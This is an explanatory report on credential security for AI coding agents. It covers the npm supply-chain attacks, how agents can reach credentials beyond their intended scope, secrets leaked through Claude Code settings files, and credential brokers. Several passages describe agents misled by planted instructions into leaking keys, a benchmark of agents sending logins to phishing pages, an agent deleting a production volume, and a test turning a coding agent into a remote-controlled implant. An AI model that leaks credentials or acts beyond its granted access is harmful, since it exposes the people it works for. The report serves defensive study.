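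GitHub fixed several of these problems. In February 2026 it added a command for configuring many packages at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026), and in April it added support for another build service, CircleCI. Until September, each package could have only one trusted workflow, so a project that used separate workflows for test and stable versions had to find a workaround. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for releases that trusted publishing could not handle, so the one-workflow limit had helped keep the old tokens in use.

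Trusted publishing worked only on machines hosted by the build services, so teams that ran builds on their own machines couldn't use it. In September 2025, npm promised in its documentation to support other machines in a future release. GitHub revoked classic tokens less than three months later. Teams with their own build machines could use granular tokens that bypass 2FA, but had to replace them at least every 90 days.

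Neither GitHub nor npm has published the share of packages that use trusted publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) says that trusted publishing covers "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider", meaning that most publishers use a build service that supports it, but doesn't say how many have adopted it. Larson reported that more than 13,000 PyPI projects had voluntarily adopted trusted publishing by May 2025. That figure does not show how many of them also disabled ordinary tokens.

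Without these numbers, nobody can say how much the reforms reduced the spread of the worms. Attacks continued after December 2025, but they might have been larger if classic tokens had still been in use. Individual cases are more informative because they show which protections the attackers got past.

### Axios: the token that remained

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a package with about 101 million downloads a week. This attack was separate from Shai-Hulud. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers took over the lead maintainer's npm account, changed its email address and used a long-lived token to publish from the command line, bypassing the project's build service.

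Reports disagree about how far axios had moved to trusted publishing. SecurityWeek says that the project had configured it for its 1.x versions, but that the release workflow also supplied an ordinary token, which npm used instead. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026) says axios still had an open issue to adopt trusted publishing. npm's documentation also contradicts SecurityWeek on the order, saying the npm program tries trusted publishing before falling back to a token. The disagreement matters for the project's normal releases but made no difference to the attack, because the attackers did not use the release workflow and npm accepted their token.

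By then GitHub had revoked every classic token and limited all granular tokens that could publish to 90 days. If these rules worked as announced, the "long-lived" token was at most three months old. VentureBeat argues that the reforms left the maintainer's account as the single point of failure. This is a fair criticism, although the article wrongly gives the limit for publishing tokens as seven days. Someone who controls an account may be able to create a new token or undo the settings that protect a package. GitHub responded in June, and high-impact accounts now become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a 2FA recovery code, according to GitHub's review of its recent changes.

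### TanStack: a valid identity for a compromised build

In about six minutes on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for web developers. *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that they published through TanStack's real trusted-publishing configuration without changing the release workflow. Akamai says this was the first wave of Shai-Hulud that did not begin with a stolen credential.

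The attackers got in through a cache, where build jobs store files for later jobs to reuse. A pull request from outside the project triggered a job that could write to the same cache as the release job. When TanStack's maintainers next merged legitimate changes, the release job loaded and ran the attackers' code, which took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish.

npm's checks all worked. The identity statement was genuine, and it named the right repository and workflow. But it could not show that the job was running only the code TanStack's maintainers had intended. The release job had become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The malicious packages even had valid provenance, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, so the sign that had exposed the fake Nx releases was missing.

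The TanStack attack showed that trusted publishing credentials can be exfiltrated, although GitHub had said at launch that they "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The tokens' short lifetime still prevents a thief from using one for weeks, but attackers who already control the job can publish immediately. Limiting each token to one package did not help much, because all 42 packages trusted the same repository.

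Trusted publishing might not have stopped the Nx attack for a similar reason. The attackers created a branch containing their own script and ran Nx's release workflow on it. npm's form has a field for the workflow's filename but not for the branch, so a job on the attackers' branch could probably have obtained a valid identity statement, unless Nx had also used the optional environment setting to require someone's approval.

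The table compares how the main attacks would have fared under two stricter arrangements. In the first, npm accepts only trusted publishing. The second adds staged publishing, where every new version waits until a maintainer approves it with 2FA.

| Attack | What the attackers used to publish | Only trusted publishing | Staged publishing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | npm token from a build job | Refuses the token, but they could probably have published from inside the job | Waits for approval |
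| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | npm tokens from infected machines | Refuses the tokens | Waits for approval |
| Axios, March 2026 | Token and control of the maintainer's account | Refuses the token, unless they could change the setting | Waits for approval, unless they could also pass 2FA |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Identity of the real release job | Accepts | Waits for approval |

GitHub added staged publishing as an option in May 2026. In June it closed the route through the cache by preventing jobs triggered by untrusted events from changing files shared with more privileged jobs. Nx had already responded to its own attack by adding manual approval with 2FA for every release. Strumpflohner describes the team's critical mistake as letting anyone who gained access to the repository publish to npm, which manual approval directly addresses.

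Since September, GitHub has recommended that maintainers allow their trusted workflows only to stage new versions, and it requires them to enable direct publishing separately. Maintainers should check every workflow they have authorized, because npm accepts a release that matches any of them. A single old workflow that can publish directly would let an attacker skip the approval step that the others require.

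Approval works only if the maintainer notices that something is wrong. TanStack's maintainers would surely have questioned 84 unexpected versions. An attacker who alters one planned release is harder to catch, because the version arrives when the maintainer expects it, from the right workflow and with valid provenance. npm scans each staged package for malware before it enables the approval button, but if the scan misses the malicious code, the maintainer has to find it by comparing the package with its source. Doing that for every release is a lot of work, especially for someone who maintains 400 packages.

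## The developer's machine: why one broad credential undoes a narrow one

Trusted publishing removes one kind of credential from a developer's machine, but many others remain, and some appear without anyone having put them there for the agent. In February 2026, a developer found that an agent with a GitHub token for one repository could clone an unrelated private repository whenever his code editor was connected to the same machine (Huang, *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*).

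### An agent whose access depended on the editor

Huang ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through chat applications, around the clock on a Raspberry Pi. He gave it a token for the repository he wanted it to work on. He also programmed on the Pi himself through VS Code's Remote-SSH extension, which lets an editor on one computer open files and run commands on another. He had turned off SSH agent forwarding, which would have let the Pi use the SSH keys on his own computer. He expected the agent to have only the access its token gave it.

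1. From VS Code, Huang started a program on the Pi inside tmux, which keeps a terminal session alive after the user disconnects. He then disconnected.
2. He asked the agent over WhatsApp to restart the program, and it did so through the tmux session.
3. He asked it to clone an unrelated private repository from that session. Git tried to get a login from VS Code, couldn't connect, and the clone failed.
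4. He reconnected VS Code to debug some other code and repeated the request. The clone succeeded, and the agent listed the repository's files.

The login came from a credential helper, a program that gives git a username and password or token. VS Code provides a helper on the remote machine, which Huang attributes to being logged in to GitHub Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Git reaches the helper through a socket, a local address that programs use to contact each other. Every process under Huang's user account, including the tmux session, could use this socket while the editor was connected. His SSH forwarding setting made no difference because the helper doesn't use SSH keys.

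GitHub's server worked correctly in step 4. It received a valid login for Huang's account, and Huang is allowed to read his own repositories. The request did not use the narrow token.

This was one test on one machine, and Huang told the agent to try the clone, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would do this unasked. It does show what the agent could do, which is enough to establish that the scoped token did not set the limit he thought it did.

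### Calculating effective authority

Effective authority includes what an agent could do with credentials it obtains along the way, so the calculation goes in rounds. Let *C*₀ be the credentials the agent can reach at the start, in files, environment variables, sockets and logged-in tools. For a credential *c*, let *P*(*c*) be the actions it permits and *N*(*c*) the new credentials that its holder could read or create. Then

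*C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ∪ ⋃ *N*(*c*), taken over all *c* in *C*ₖ.

Repeat this until nothing new appears, and call the final set *C*\*. The effective authority is

*E* = ⋃ *P*(*c*), taken over all *c* in *C*\*.

Suppose Dana gives her agent a token that can only read the repository `shop`, but her home directory contains an administrator's login for the cloud account where the shop runs.

| Round | Credential within reach | What the agent could do with it |
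|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read-only GitHub token for `shop` | Read the shop's code |
| 0 | Administrator's cloud login | Delete servers, read stored secrets, create new keys |
| 1 | New cloud key, created with that login | The same, even after Dana's login expires |
| 1 | Database password from the cloud's secret store | Change customer records directly |
| 1 | Deployment job's GitHub token, from the same store | Write to `shop` and Dana's other repositories |

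The agent can now write to the repository, even though the token it got for it is read-only. Narrowing or deleting that token would not change *E*, because the deployment token can also read `shop`. If Dana removes the cloud login instead, *E* shrinks to reading `shop`. A cleanup should therefore start with the broadest credentials and those that can create or reveal others.

Attackers already follow chains from one credential to the next. According to it-daily's *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials*, GitGuardian found a new variant of the npm worm that checks 469 places for credentials, and a token from a developer's machine can give access to source code that contains cloud credentials.

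Some services require two things together, such as a password and a code sent by email. Neither permits anything by itself, so the formula has to treat the pair as one credential. *E* can also change while the files on the disk stay the same, as it did for Huang's agent in a single afternoon.

### An inventory of an ordinary machine

The breadth and lifetime below are typical, and individual setups vary.

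| Where | Usual breadth | Usual lifetime | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` files | The project's database passwords and API keys, sometimes for production | Until someone changes them | Keep only test values on the laptop |
| Cloud profiles | Everything the developer's cloud role allows, often administration | Hours for a browser login, unlimited for a stored key | Browser login with a limited role for daily work |
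| Package-manager files | Reading private packages, sometimes publishing | At most 90 days for npm publishing tokens, often longer elsewhere | Trusted publishing |
| SSH keys and SSH agents | Every server and code host that accepts the key | Usually unlimited | A separate key for each purpose; no forwarding to the agent's machine |
| Command-line logins | Often everything the account may do | Hours to unlimited | Log out of tools the agent doesn't need |
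| Shell history | Any password typed as part of a command | As long as the password works | Change the password; enter secrets at a prompt |
| Browser sessions | Whatever the user can do on the website, often including creating tokens | Days to months | Keep the browser profile out of the agent's reach |
| MCP configuration | Everything the tool's API key allows | Usually unlimited | OAuth login where available, otherwise a narrow key |
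| Agent settings and transcripts | The login for the AI service, and secrets from earlier commands | As long as each secret works | Revoke exposed secrets; approve patterns of commands |

An SSH agent is a non-AI program that holds unlocked keys and signs login requests for other programs. A coding agent can therefore use it to log in to servers without reading a key.

The remedy is often unavailable for MCP servers. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025, of which 2,117 were valid. The second most common type of valid secret was the PostgreSQL connection string, which lets its holder log in to a database directly.

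Deleting an entry from a settings file may also leave a copy behind. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, stores its login session and MCP configuration in `~/.claude.json` and keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files.

### How an approval prompt came to store passwords

Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. A developer who tires of this can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and the program then adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Two such rules might look like this:

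```
"allow": [
  "Bash(npm test:*)",
  "Bash(PGPASSWORD=marigold7 psql -h db.shop.example)"
]
```

The first is a pattern that covers any test command. The second is the exact command, including the database password.

The file is supposed to stay on the developer's machine. Claude Code adds it to a list of files for git to ignore, but that list is part of the developer's own git settings and is not copied with the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* explains that the list therefore does not protect a clone on another machine, a folder that only later becomes a repository, or a file somebody has already committed.

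Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub for this file on 1–3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 held at least one real secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 43 SSH logins for public servers. Apiiro then added older versions of the file, settings files that teams share deliberately and saved agent transcripts, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. It did not test whether the secrets still worked, although one organization confirmed that its key did.

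GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted all the credentials that developers had pushed to GitHub in these files since January 2025, including those since deleted. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects. Of the credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian does not know why. A change in the program may explain the fall, but neither company's count can confirm this.

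The same file also reached the npm registry. *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (TechTalks, 2026) reports that the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. In 33 cases the file held live credentials.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company was looking into ways to prevent this. He also argued that the exposed copies must have been made by hand, since the program excludes the file from git when it creates it. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 leaked secrets and found every one in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes, which makes handwritten entries unlikely. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was named as co-author of a commit that changed the file.

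Only about 1% of the copies Apiiro found contained a secret. Nobody knows the share among files that developers never published. An agent on the same machine can read a file whether or not it was published.

### How broad and how old the credentials are

*99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports BlueFlag Security's findings on tokens with access to companies' code repositories. Of the tokens measured, 99% had no expiry date, 84% could change code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days. In six out of ten organizations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could clone every repository. Agents ran under developer and service accounts, 68% of which had administrator permissions.

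BlueFlag is a security company that draws attention to this kind of access, so these findings suit it, and the organizations it measured are unlikely to be a random sample of all companies. The 99% is also a share of existing tokens, which overrepresents those that last. Suppose a company has 1,000 permanent tokens and issues another 1,000 every day that expire after an hour. At any moment only about 42 of the short-lived ones exist, so 96% of its tokens have no expiry date, even though nearly all the tokens it issues do expire. The permanent tokens are no less dangerous for this, because an agent can still find them.

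The best data on the secrets stored on individual machines come from the second version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole secrets from 6,943 machines in late 2025. GitGuardian rescanned the stolen data with its own software. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. The working GitHub tokens included 581 personal access tokens and 386 OAuth tokens, but only 104 fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to one repository and had been available for three years by then.

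GitGuardian puts the share of machines with more than ten secrets at about 30% in its full report and 44% on its summary page. The chart on the summary page supports 44% and shows about 30% for machines with more than twenty secrets. Build servers made up 59% of the machines, so the data only partly describe laptops. Every machine had installed an infected npm package, so the data exclude developers who never use npm.

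GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of public commits grew by 43% in the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as others over the year, but by December the two rates were roughly equal. More worryingly, when GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026.

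Agents can also leak credentials by running other people's tools. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace. After filtering for code and text that handles credentials, the researchers ran 3,156 skills in isolated containers with fake credentials, three times on ordinary requests and three times with planted instructions. This flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers read each one and cleared 907, mostly because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of what the skill did. The remaining 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 deliberately.

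Of the 1,371 leaks caused by carelessness, 1,007 were debugging messages. Printing a token used to put it on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the skill, the harness copies the output into the model's context, and the token may stay in the saved transcript long afterwards. The study covers a single marketplace, so the 3.1% may not hold elsewhere, but harnesses generally copy output into the context this way.

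### Remove, replace, narrow, separate

The most effective step is to get rid of credentials nobody needs. Dana should revoke each one at the service that issued it, since deleting a file removes only that copy. In GitGuardian's data from the worm, each live secret appeared in about eight places. If Dana had a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, her chance of finding all eight would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. Revoking the secret disables every copy at once. BlueFlag's figure of 47% unused tokens suggests that many could be revoked without anyone noticing, although some will turn out to belong to infrequent jobs, such as one that runs twice a year.

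A browser login that lasts eight hours is safer than a permanent cloud key because a stolen or forgotten login soon stops working. But the agent usually runs while Dana is working, when her login is still valid. Some tools also store a second token that renews the login, which can make it last much longer than advertised. The login should also lack permission to create permanent keys, because otherwise the agent in the example above could create one during the eight hours and keep it.

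Dana can use a role that can only read logs for daily work and switch to an administrator's role when she needs it, preferably from somewhere the agent doesn't run. Narrowing her credentials this way protects better against a misled agent than shortening their lifetime. But she can only narrow them as far as each service allows, and Railway still doesn't offer a token limited to domains. She also has to know what each token permits, which Crane did not know about the token his agent found at PocketOS.

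**Separate.** The agent can run where the remaining credentials aren't. There are three common ways to do this:

- *A separate user account* on the same machine can't read Dana's home directory if she sets its permissions correctly. Files she shares with the agent, such as the project folder, remain readable.
- *A container* is an isolated environment that contains only the files and variables Dana puts into it.
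- *A remote machine* has its own disk, and nothing from the laptop is on it unless someone copies or forwards it there.

For a container, the command might be:

```
docker run -it \
  -v "$PWD":/work -w /work \
  -e GITHUB_TOKEN="$SHOP_READ_TOKEN" \
  agent-image
```

The `-v` option shares the current project folder, and `-e` passes in one token through the environment variable that GitHub's tools read. The agent can't read Dana's SSH keys, cloud profiles or browser sessions, because she has not shared her home directory. It can still read any `.env` file in the project and any password saved in the project's git settings. If Dana also shares the socket that controls Docker, as some development tools require, the agent can start a second container with access to her whole home directory.

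Huang's agent was already on a remote machine, but that didn't separate it from his login, because he worked there under the same user account and his editor made the login available there. If the agent had had its own account on the Pi, it should not have been able to reach the editor's socket. But it would still have regained access if Huang had let it keep typing into his tmux session, where commands run as him. Of the remedies he suggests, signing out of Copilot on the agent's machine is the most direct, and keeping the agent on its own machine is the most thorough. Huang notes that opening a fresh editor window doesn't fully solve the problem, because the socket exists for as long as the editor is connected.

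Rules in the agent's own settings are weaker than separation. Anthropic's example configuration forbids Claude Code to read `.env` files and a folder of secrets. Such a rule can stop the agent from opening the file by accident, but it doesn't stop a test program from loading `.env` when it starts, and the agent can read whatever that program prints.

### Rotation and secret scanning

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one, either on a schedule or after a leak. It is the only way to disable copies that nobody can delete. Withdrawing an npm package that contains a secret, for example, doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single published container image, so removing it from the source code would have achieved very little. But scheduled rotation puts the new credential in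 the same file as the old one, where the agent can read it just as easily. Many teams also put off rotation because changing a password can break a running system, which helps explain why so many secrets from 2022 still work.

Scanning looks for secrets in files or in code that a developer is about to publish. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends several layers of protection. The simplest is to list the settings file in the project's own `.gitignore`, which is copied with the repository. GitLab's paid plans can also reject any push that adds a file with that name. The server enforces this rule, so an agent on the laptop can't switch it off. However, the rule doesn't block changes to a copy already in the repository, and a rule set for a group of projects doesn't apply to projects created before the rule.

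A third layer scans the contents of each push for secrets. These scanners mainly look for known formats, such as a company's prefix followed by a long random string, so they can miss a password like `marigold7`. Apiiro tried two popular scanners on the 1,122 files that contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Even if a scanner caught every secret in outgoing code, the secrets would still be on the laptop.

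### Whether a cleanup that is never finished is worth doing

The obvious objection is that nobody will ever find every credential. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* cites a GitGuardian analysis that found an average of 150 secrets per machine in a sample of developers' machines, though it warns against applying this average to all developers. Some of the secrets were in coding agents' history files, where few people would look. Secrets managers, which are programs meant to keep passwords out of code, don't seem to solve the problem either. GitGuardian (2025) found leaked secrets in 5.1% of repositories that used one, compared with 4.6% of GitHub repositories overall. Projects that use secrets managers probably have more secrets to lose, so this doesn't mean that the tools cause leaks, but it does show that they don't always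 prevent them. If a single administrator's login undoes every narrow token, a cleanup that misses only that login may change nothing, even if it finds the other 149 credentials.

That last point is correct if the remaining credential is the administrator's login, but not if it is a key for a weather service. *E* depends more on which credentials remain than on how many. The powerful ones are usually easier to list, because the cloud provider, the code host and the package registry can each show an account's owner which keys exist. Dana can start from those lists without searching her disk. The lists also include credentials that she has forgotten are on her machine.

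The objection is much weaker against separation. If Dana deletes secrets from her home directory instead, she doesn't know how many there are, and any she misses stay exposed. A new container starts with nothing from that directory, and she adds what the task needs. If she forgets something, the agent gets an error and she notices. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, applied to files instead of requests. She still has to check the project folder and whatever the tools forward, but that is a much shorter list.

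Dana can also test the result, as Huang did. From the session in which the agent runs, she can enter:

```
gh auth status
ssh-add -l
aws sts get-caller-identity
git ls-remote https://github.com/dana/private-notes.git
```

The first three commands show which GitHub login, SSH keys and Amazon account a process in that session would use. The fourth tries to read a repository the agent shouldn't be able to reach. Each should fail or show only the narrow identity that Dana intended. She should run them once with her editor closed and once with it connected, since Huang would have passed the test only with the editor closed. The commands take a minute and cover several of the broadest credentials in the inventory, but passing doesn't prove that the environment is clean, because they won't find a password in an oddly named file.

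Even a clean environment contains the credential the agent needs for its task, and the agent can read it, print it or send it somewhere. Dana can avoid that by leaving the credential with a credential broker, a separate program that attaches it to permitted requests.

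## Credential brokers and hardware-bound keys: letting an agent use a key it cannot read

Because a broker holds the secret in its own process, planted text cannot make the agent print or upload it.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe such a broker in enough detail to follow a single request through it. They built a prototype that agents reach through an MCP server. (CapSeal is a different system from CapScope, the check inside the harness that Bouras and colleagues built.)

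### One request through a broker

Suppose Dana's agent has to add a domain to `shop`. Her hosting company, like Railway, has a GraphQL API and offers no token limited to domains, so she stores an account-wide token in the broker.

1. The agent opens a session with the broker. The broker learns from the operating system which process is connecting, so the agent cannot pose as another program.
2. The agent asks for a capability. It gives the name of the secret, which it knows, and the scope it wants: the method `POST`, the host, the path `/graphql` and a description of the permitted request body.
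3. The broker compares this with Dana's policy. It can refuse, ask a person to approve, or grant the capability, in which case the agent gets a handle that works only in this session.
4. The agent sends the handle and the request body, with a sequence number, a random number and the time. The broker rejects repeated messages, expired handles and calls beyond the quota.
5. The broker checks the method, host, path, size, headers and body. It rejects any authorization header that the agent supplied, adds Dana's token and sends the request. It strips credentials from the response before returning it.
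6. The broker records the action in a log whose entries are cryptographically chained, so later tampering is detectable.

The check on the body matters most here. Every request to a GraphQL API has the same method, host and path, so those three restrictions would let `volumeDelete` through as readily as a new domain. CapSeal describes permitted bodies in JSON Type Definition, a small language for the structure of data. A schema that only required a text field named `query` would also let the deletion through. Dana needs one that fixes the text of the query:

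```
{ "properties": {
    "query": { "enum": [
      "mutation($d: String!) { addDomain(project: \"shop\", domain: $d) }" ] },
    "variables": { "properties": { "d": { "type": "string" } } } } }
```

With this schema, the agent can choose only the domain name, so the broker gives Dana the domain-only permission that her hosting company doesn't offer.

Dana's policy also has to limit the scope in advance. The agent proposes the scope in step 2, so if the policy allowed every proposal, a misled agent would get whatever access it requested.

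The broker runs on the laptop, where an agent can often bypass controls. But if only the broker has the token, the hosting company refuses any request the agent sends it directly, because that request carries no credential. This works as long as the agent can't reach another credential for the same account or get inside the broker. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps the two processes apart and that the attacker has no administrator access. A broker running under Dana's own user account would fit that assumption poorly, because the agent could probably read its files. An agent that can run `sudo` without a password, or use the Docker socket, would break the assumption completely.

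SSH needs a different arrangement, because a process with access to an SSH agent can log in without reading the key. CapSeal therefore runs the remote command itself. The capability specifies the server, the user and how the command must begin, and it limits the number of arguments and the size of the output. It also pins the server's host key so that an impostor cannot take the server's place. Jin and colleagues accept that workflows built on SSH agent forwarding will have to change.

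### What the CapSeal evaluation measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that give the agent the secret directly. They tested each system with an ordinary task, a prompt to reveal the key, and a prompt to use the key outside the permitted scope.

| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the HTTP API key | 100% | 0% |
| Revealed the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
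| Used a credential outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Completed the ordinary task | 100% | 100% |

The first row supports the main claim that the agent could not reveal a key it didn't have. Because the tests were scripted and used fixed prompts, the 100% is not an estimate of how often a real agent would give up a key.

The third row provides no evidence that CapSeal's scope checks help, because the baselines did equally well without them. The reported confidence interval, from 0 to 3.7%, corresponds to about 100 runs of each case, but more runs would not solve the problem. The test needs a situation in which an agent with the bare key misuses it, such as one where the agent has a broad hosting token and a prompt leads it to delete something.

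The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command. Both tests used servers on the same machine and excluded the model's inference time. A developer would not notice either delay, so speed is not a reason to give an agent the key.

### Two experiments on a commercial vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker already in production, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for the company that makes the vault. For each outside service, the vault keeps a record, called a connector, that contains the service's web address and the secret. Code that an agent runs in the company's sandbox gets only the connector's name.

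In September 2026 they ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with one for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand, then looked for the credential in several places:

- They searched 20 environment variables and 12 file locations where credentials usually lie, and found none.
- They sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. None returned a credential.
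- They called OpenAI's API, which answered that the request had no authentication, so the vault had not attached the GitHub key to a request for another company.
- They tried the internal addresses from which Amazon's and Google's cloud machines obtain credentials. Neither answered.

A sandbox without a network connection would also leak nothing, so the experiment needed a request that worked. The code called GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the account's identity, so the vault had attached the key.

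All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a header and FRED requires it in the URL. FRED rejected the request, which Kenney and colleagues present as a safe failure. The failure also weakens the first experiment, because no successful call showed that the vault was attaching the FRED key at all. The GitHub experiment is better evidence. Neither experiment tested redirects, where a permitted website sends the caller to another address. A broker that follows a redirect with the key still attached could send the key to a site that isn't permitted.

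### Who decides where the credential goes

Agents are not very good at judging where a credential belongs. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models tools for opening web pages and submitting forms, along with invented account details, and tested them on real and fake login pages for 15 fictional services. In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the other, the user asked it only to sort an inbox in which one message linked to a login page.

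Agents asked to log in sent account details to the fake pages in 19.9% of cases with Claude Sonnet 5, the best model, and in 76.7% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Every model leaked less when asked to sort an inbox, but none avoided leaks entirely. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate was 31.2% when asked to log in and 1.8% when asked to sort an inbox, but the share of genuine logins it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Ahmed and colleagues count those undone logins as false refusals, which seems harsh when the user had only asked for a sorted inbox.

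Some of the leaks are debatable too. One of the eight tricks uses the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, and Opus 4.8 submitted the login details in 90.6% of those cases when asked to log in. Anyone who intercepts the traffic can read a password sent this way, but many people would call that carelessness rather than phishing. The benchmark uses each trick equally often, so without this one Opus 4.8's leak rate would be about 23%, which is still high.

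The other tricks include misspelled domains, look-alike characters, bare IP addresses and certificate warnings. A program can check for all eight. A broker that attaches a token only to encrypted requests for one listed host, and verifies the host's certificate, would refuse every one of them, however convincing the page looked. Instructions in the prompt reduced leaks but did not prevent them all. GPT-5-mini leaked credentials in 71.9% of cases without guidance, and in 22.4% when the prompt gave it the official domain and told it to compare domains. The benchmark's "vault policy" is an instruction in the prompt too, so nobody has yet run these tests against a broker that enforces the rule.

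Ahmed and colleagues tested account logins, so their rates may not carry over to developer tokens. A coding agent usually sends its GitHub token through a tool already configured with GitHub's address, so the agent has fewer chances to send the token to the wrong place.

### Hiding a key and limiting its use

A broker that hides a key protects it against copying. Scoping limits what anyone can do with the key, whether they have a copy or can only use it through the broker. Product descriptions often conflate these two protections, but a system can have either without the other. The table applies both to an agent that tries to delete Dana's database.

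| Arrangement | Can someone copy the token and use it elsewhere? | Can the agent delete the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token in a file | Yes | Yes |
| Domain-only token in a file | Yes, but only for domains | No |
| Account-wide token in a broker that forwards any request to the host | No | Yes |
| Account-wide token in a broker that permits only `addDomain` | No | No |
| Domain-only token in a broker | No | No |

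The third arrangement would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The agent would have requested `volumeDelete`, the broker would have attached the token, and the API would have deleted the volume. Railway's remote MCP server has some of the same weakness because, although its token is short-lived, it offers tools that delete backups.

Checking the host also does not stop an agent from leaking private text on a permitted host. An agent whose GitHub token is held by a broker can still post a private README as a public comment, because both the repository and the comment are on GitHub.

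A broker also has to check for requests that create new credentials. If it lets the agent create an API token and returns the response unchanged, the agent can read the new token. CapSeal removes credentials from responses, which would help if it recognized the token, but refusing the request is safer.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this about their own product. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, up to a maximum of 25. With the vault in place, their score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are expert judgments, but their reason for the smaller drop is sound: custody "does not narrow provider-side scopes".

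Scope also determines how much damage a copied key can do. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace took Claude credentials from a compromised machine. They used a shared set of text files on Anthropic's platform to send jobs to the coding agent on that machine. The agent explored the simulated company's network and sent out a 1 GB file, all through the address it normally uses to reach the model. An ordinary API key could access the shared files, but an OAuth login could not. Many developers probably think a language model key can only be used to buy answers, not to control an agent remotely.

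### The OpenCode breach and the cost of keeping keys together

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its maker also runs Console, an optional hosted service that acts as a credential broker for teams using AI services. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which attaches the key to members' requests without ever showing it to them.

On the night of 16 October 2026 an intruder broke into OpenCode. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the intruder got in through an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode told 1.4% of Console users that the provider keys saved in their workspaces might be exposed. It hasn't said how many people that is. Its founder claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure was for OpenCode as a whole. The breach did not affect keys that developers had entered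 only in the desktop or command-line program, which were stored on their own machines.

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) collects reports from users who found charges they did not recognize. One user reported charges of $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and another reported losing $1,700. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used the keys, so the evidence linking the charges to the breach is limited to the users' reports and the timing.

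Deleting a key from Console did not help, because Console had only a copy, and the provider went on accepting every other copy until somebody revoked the key with the provider. A spending budget set in Console also failed, because Console counts only the requests that pass through it, and a thief sends requests directly to the provider. Unlike a limit in the broker, a limit set by the provider also restrains someone who has stolen keys from the broker.

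Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, OpenAI restored access and returned credits used during the attack, and Google suspended projects in which it detected abuse. Suspending a project stops the thief quickly but also stops the owner's own programs. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* adds that an OpenCode co-founder announced refunds.

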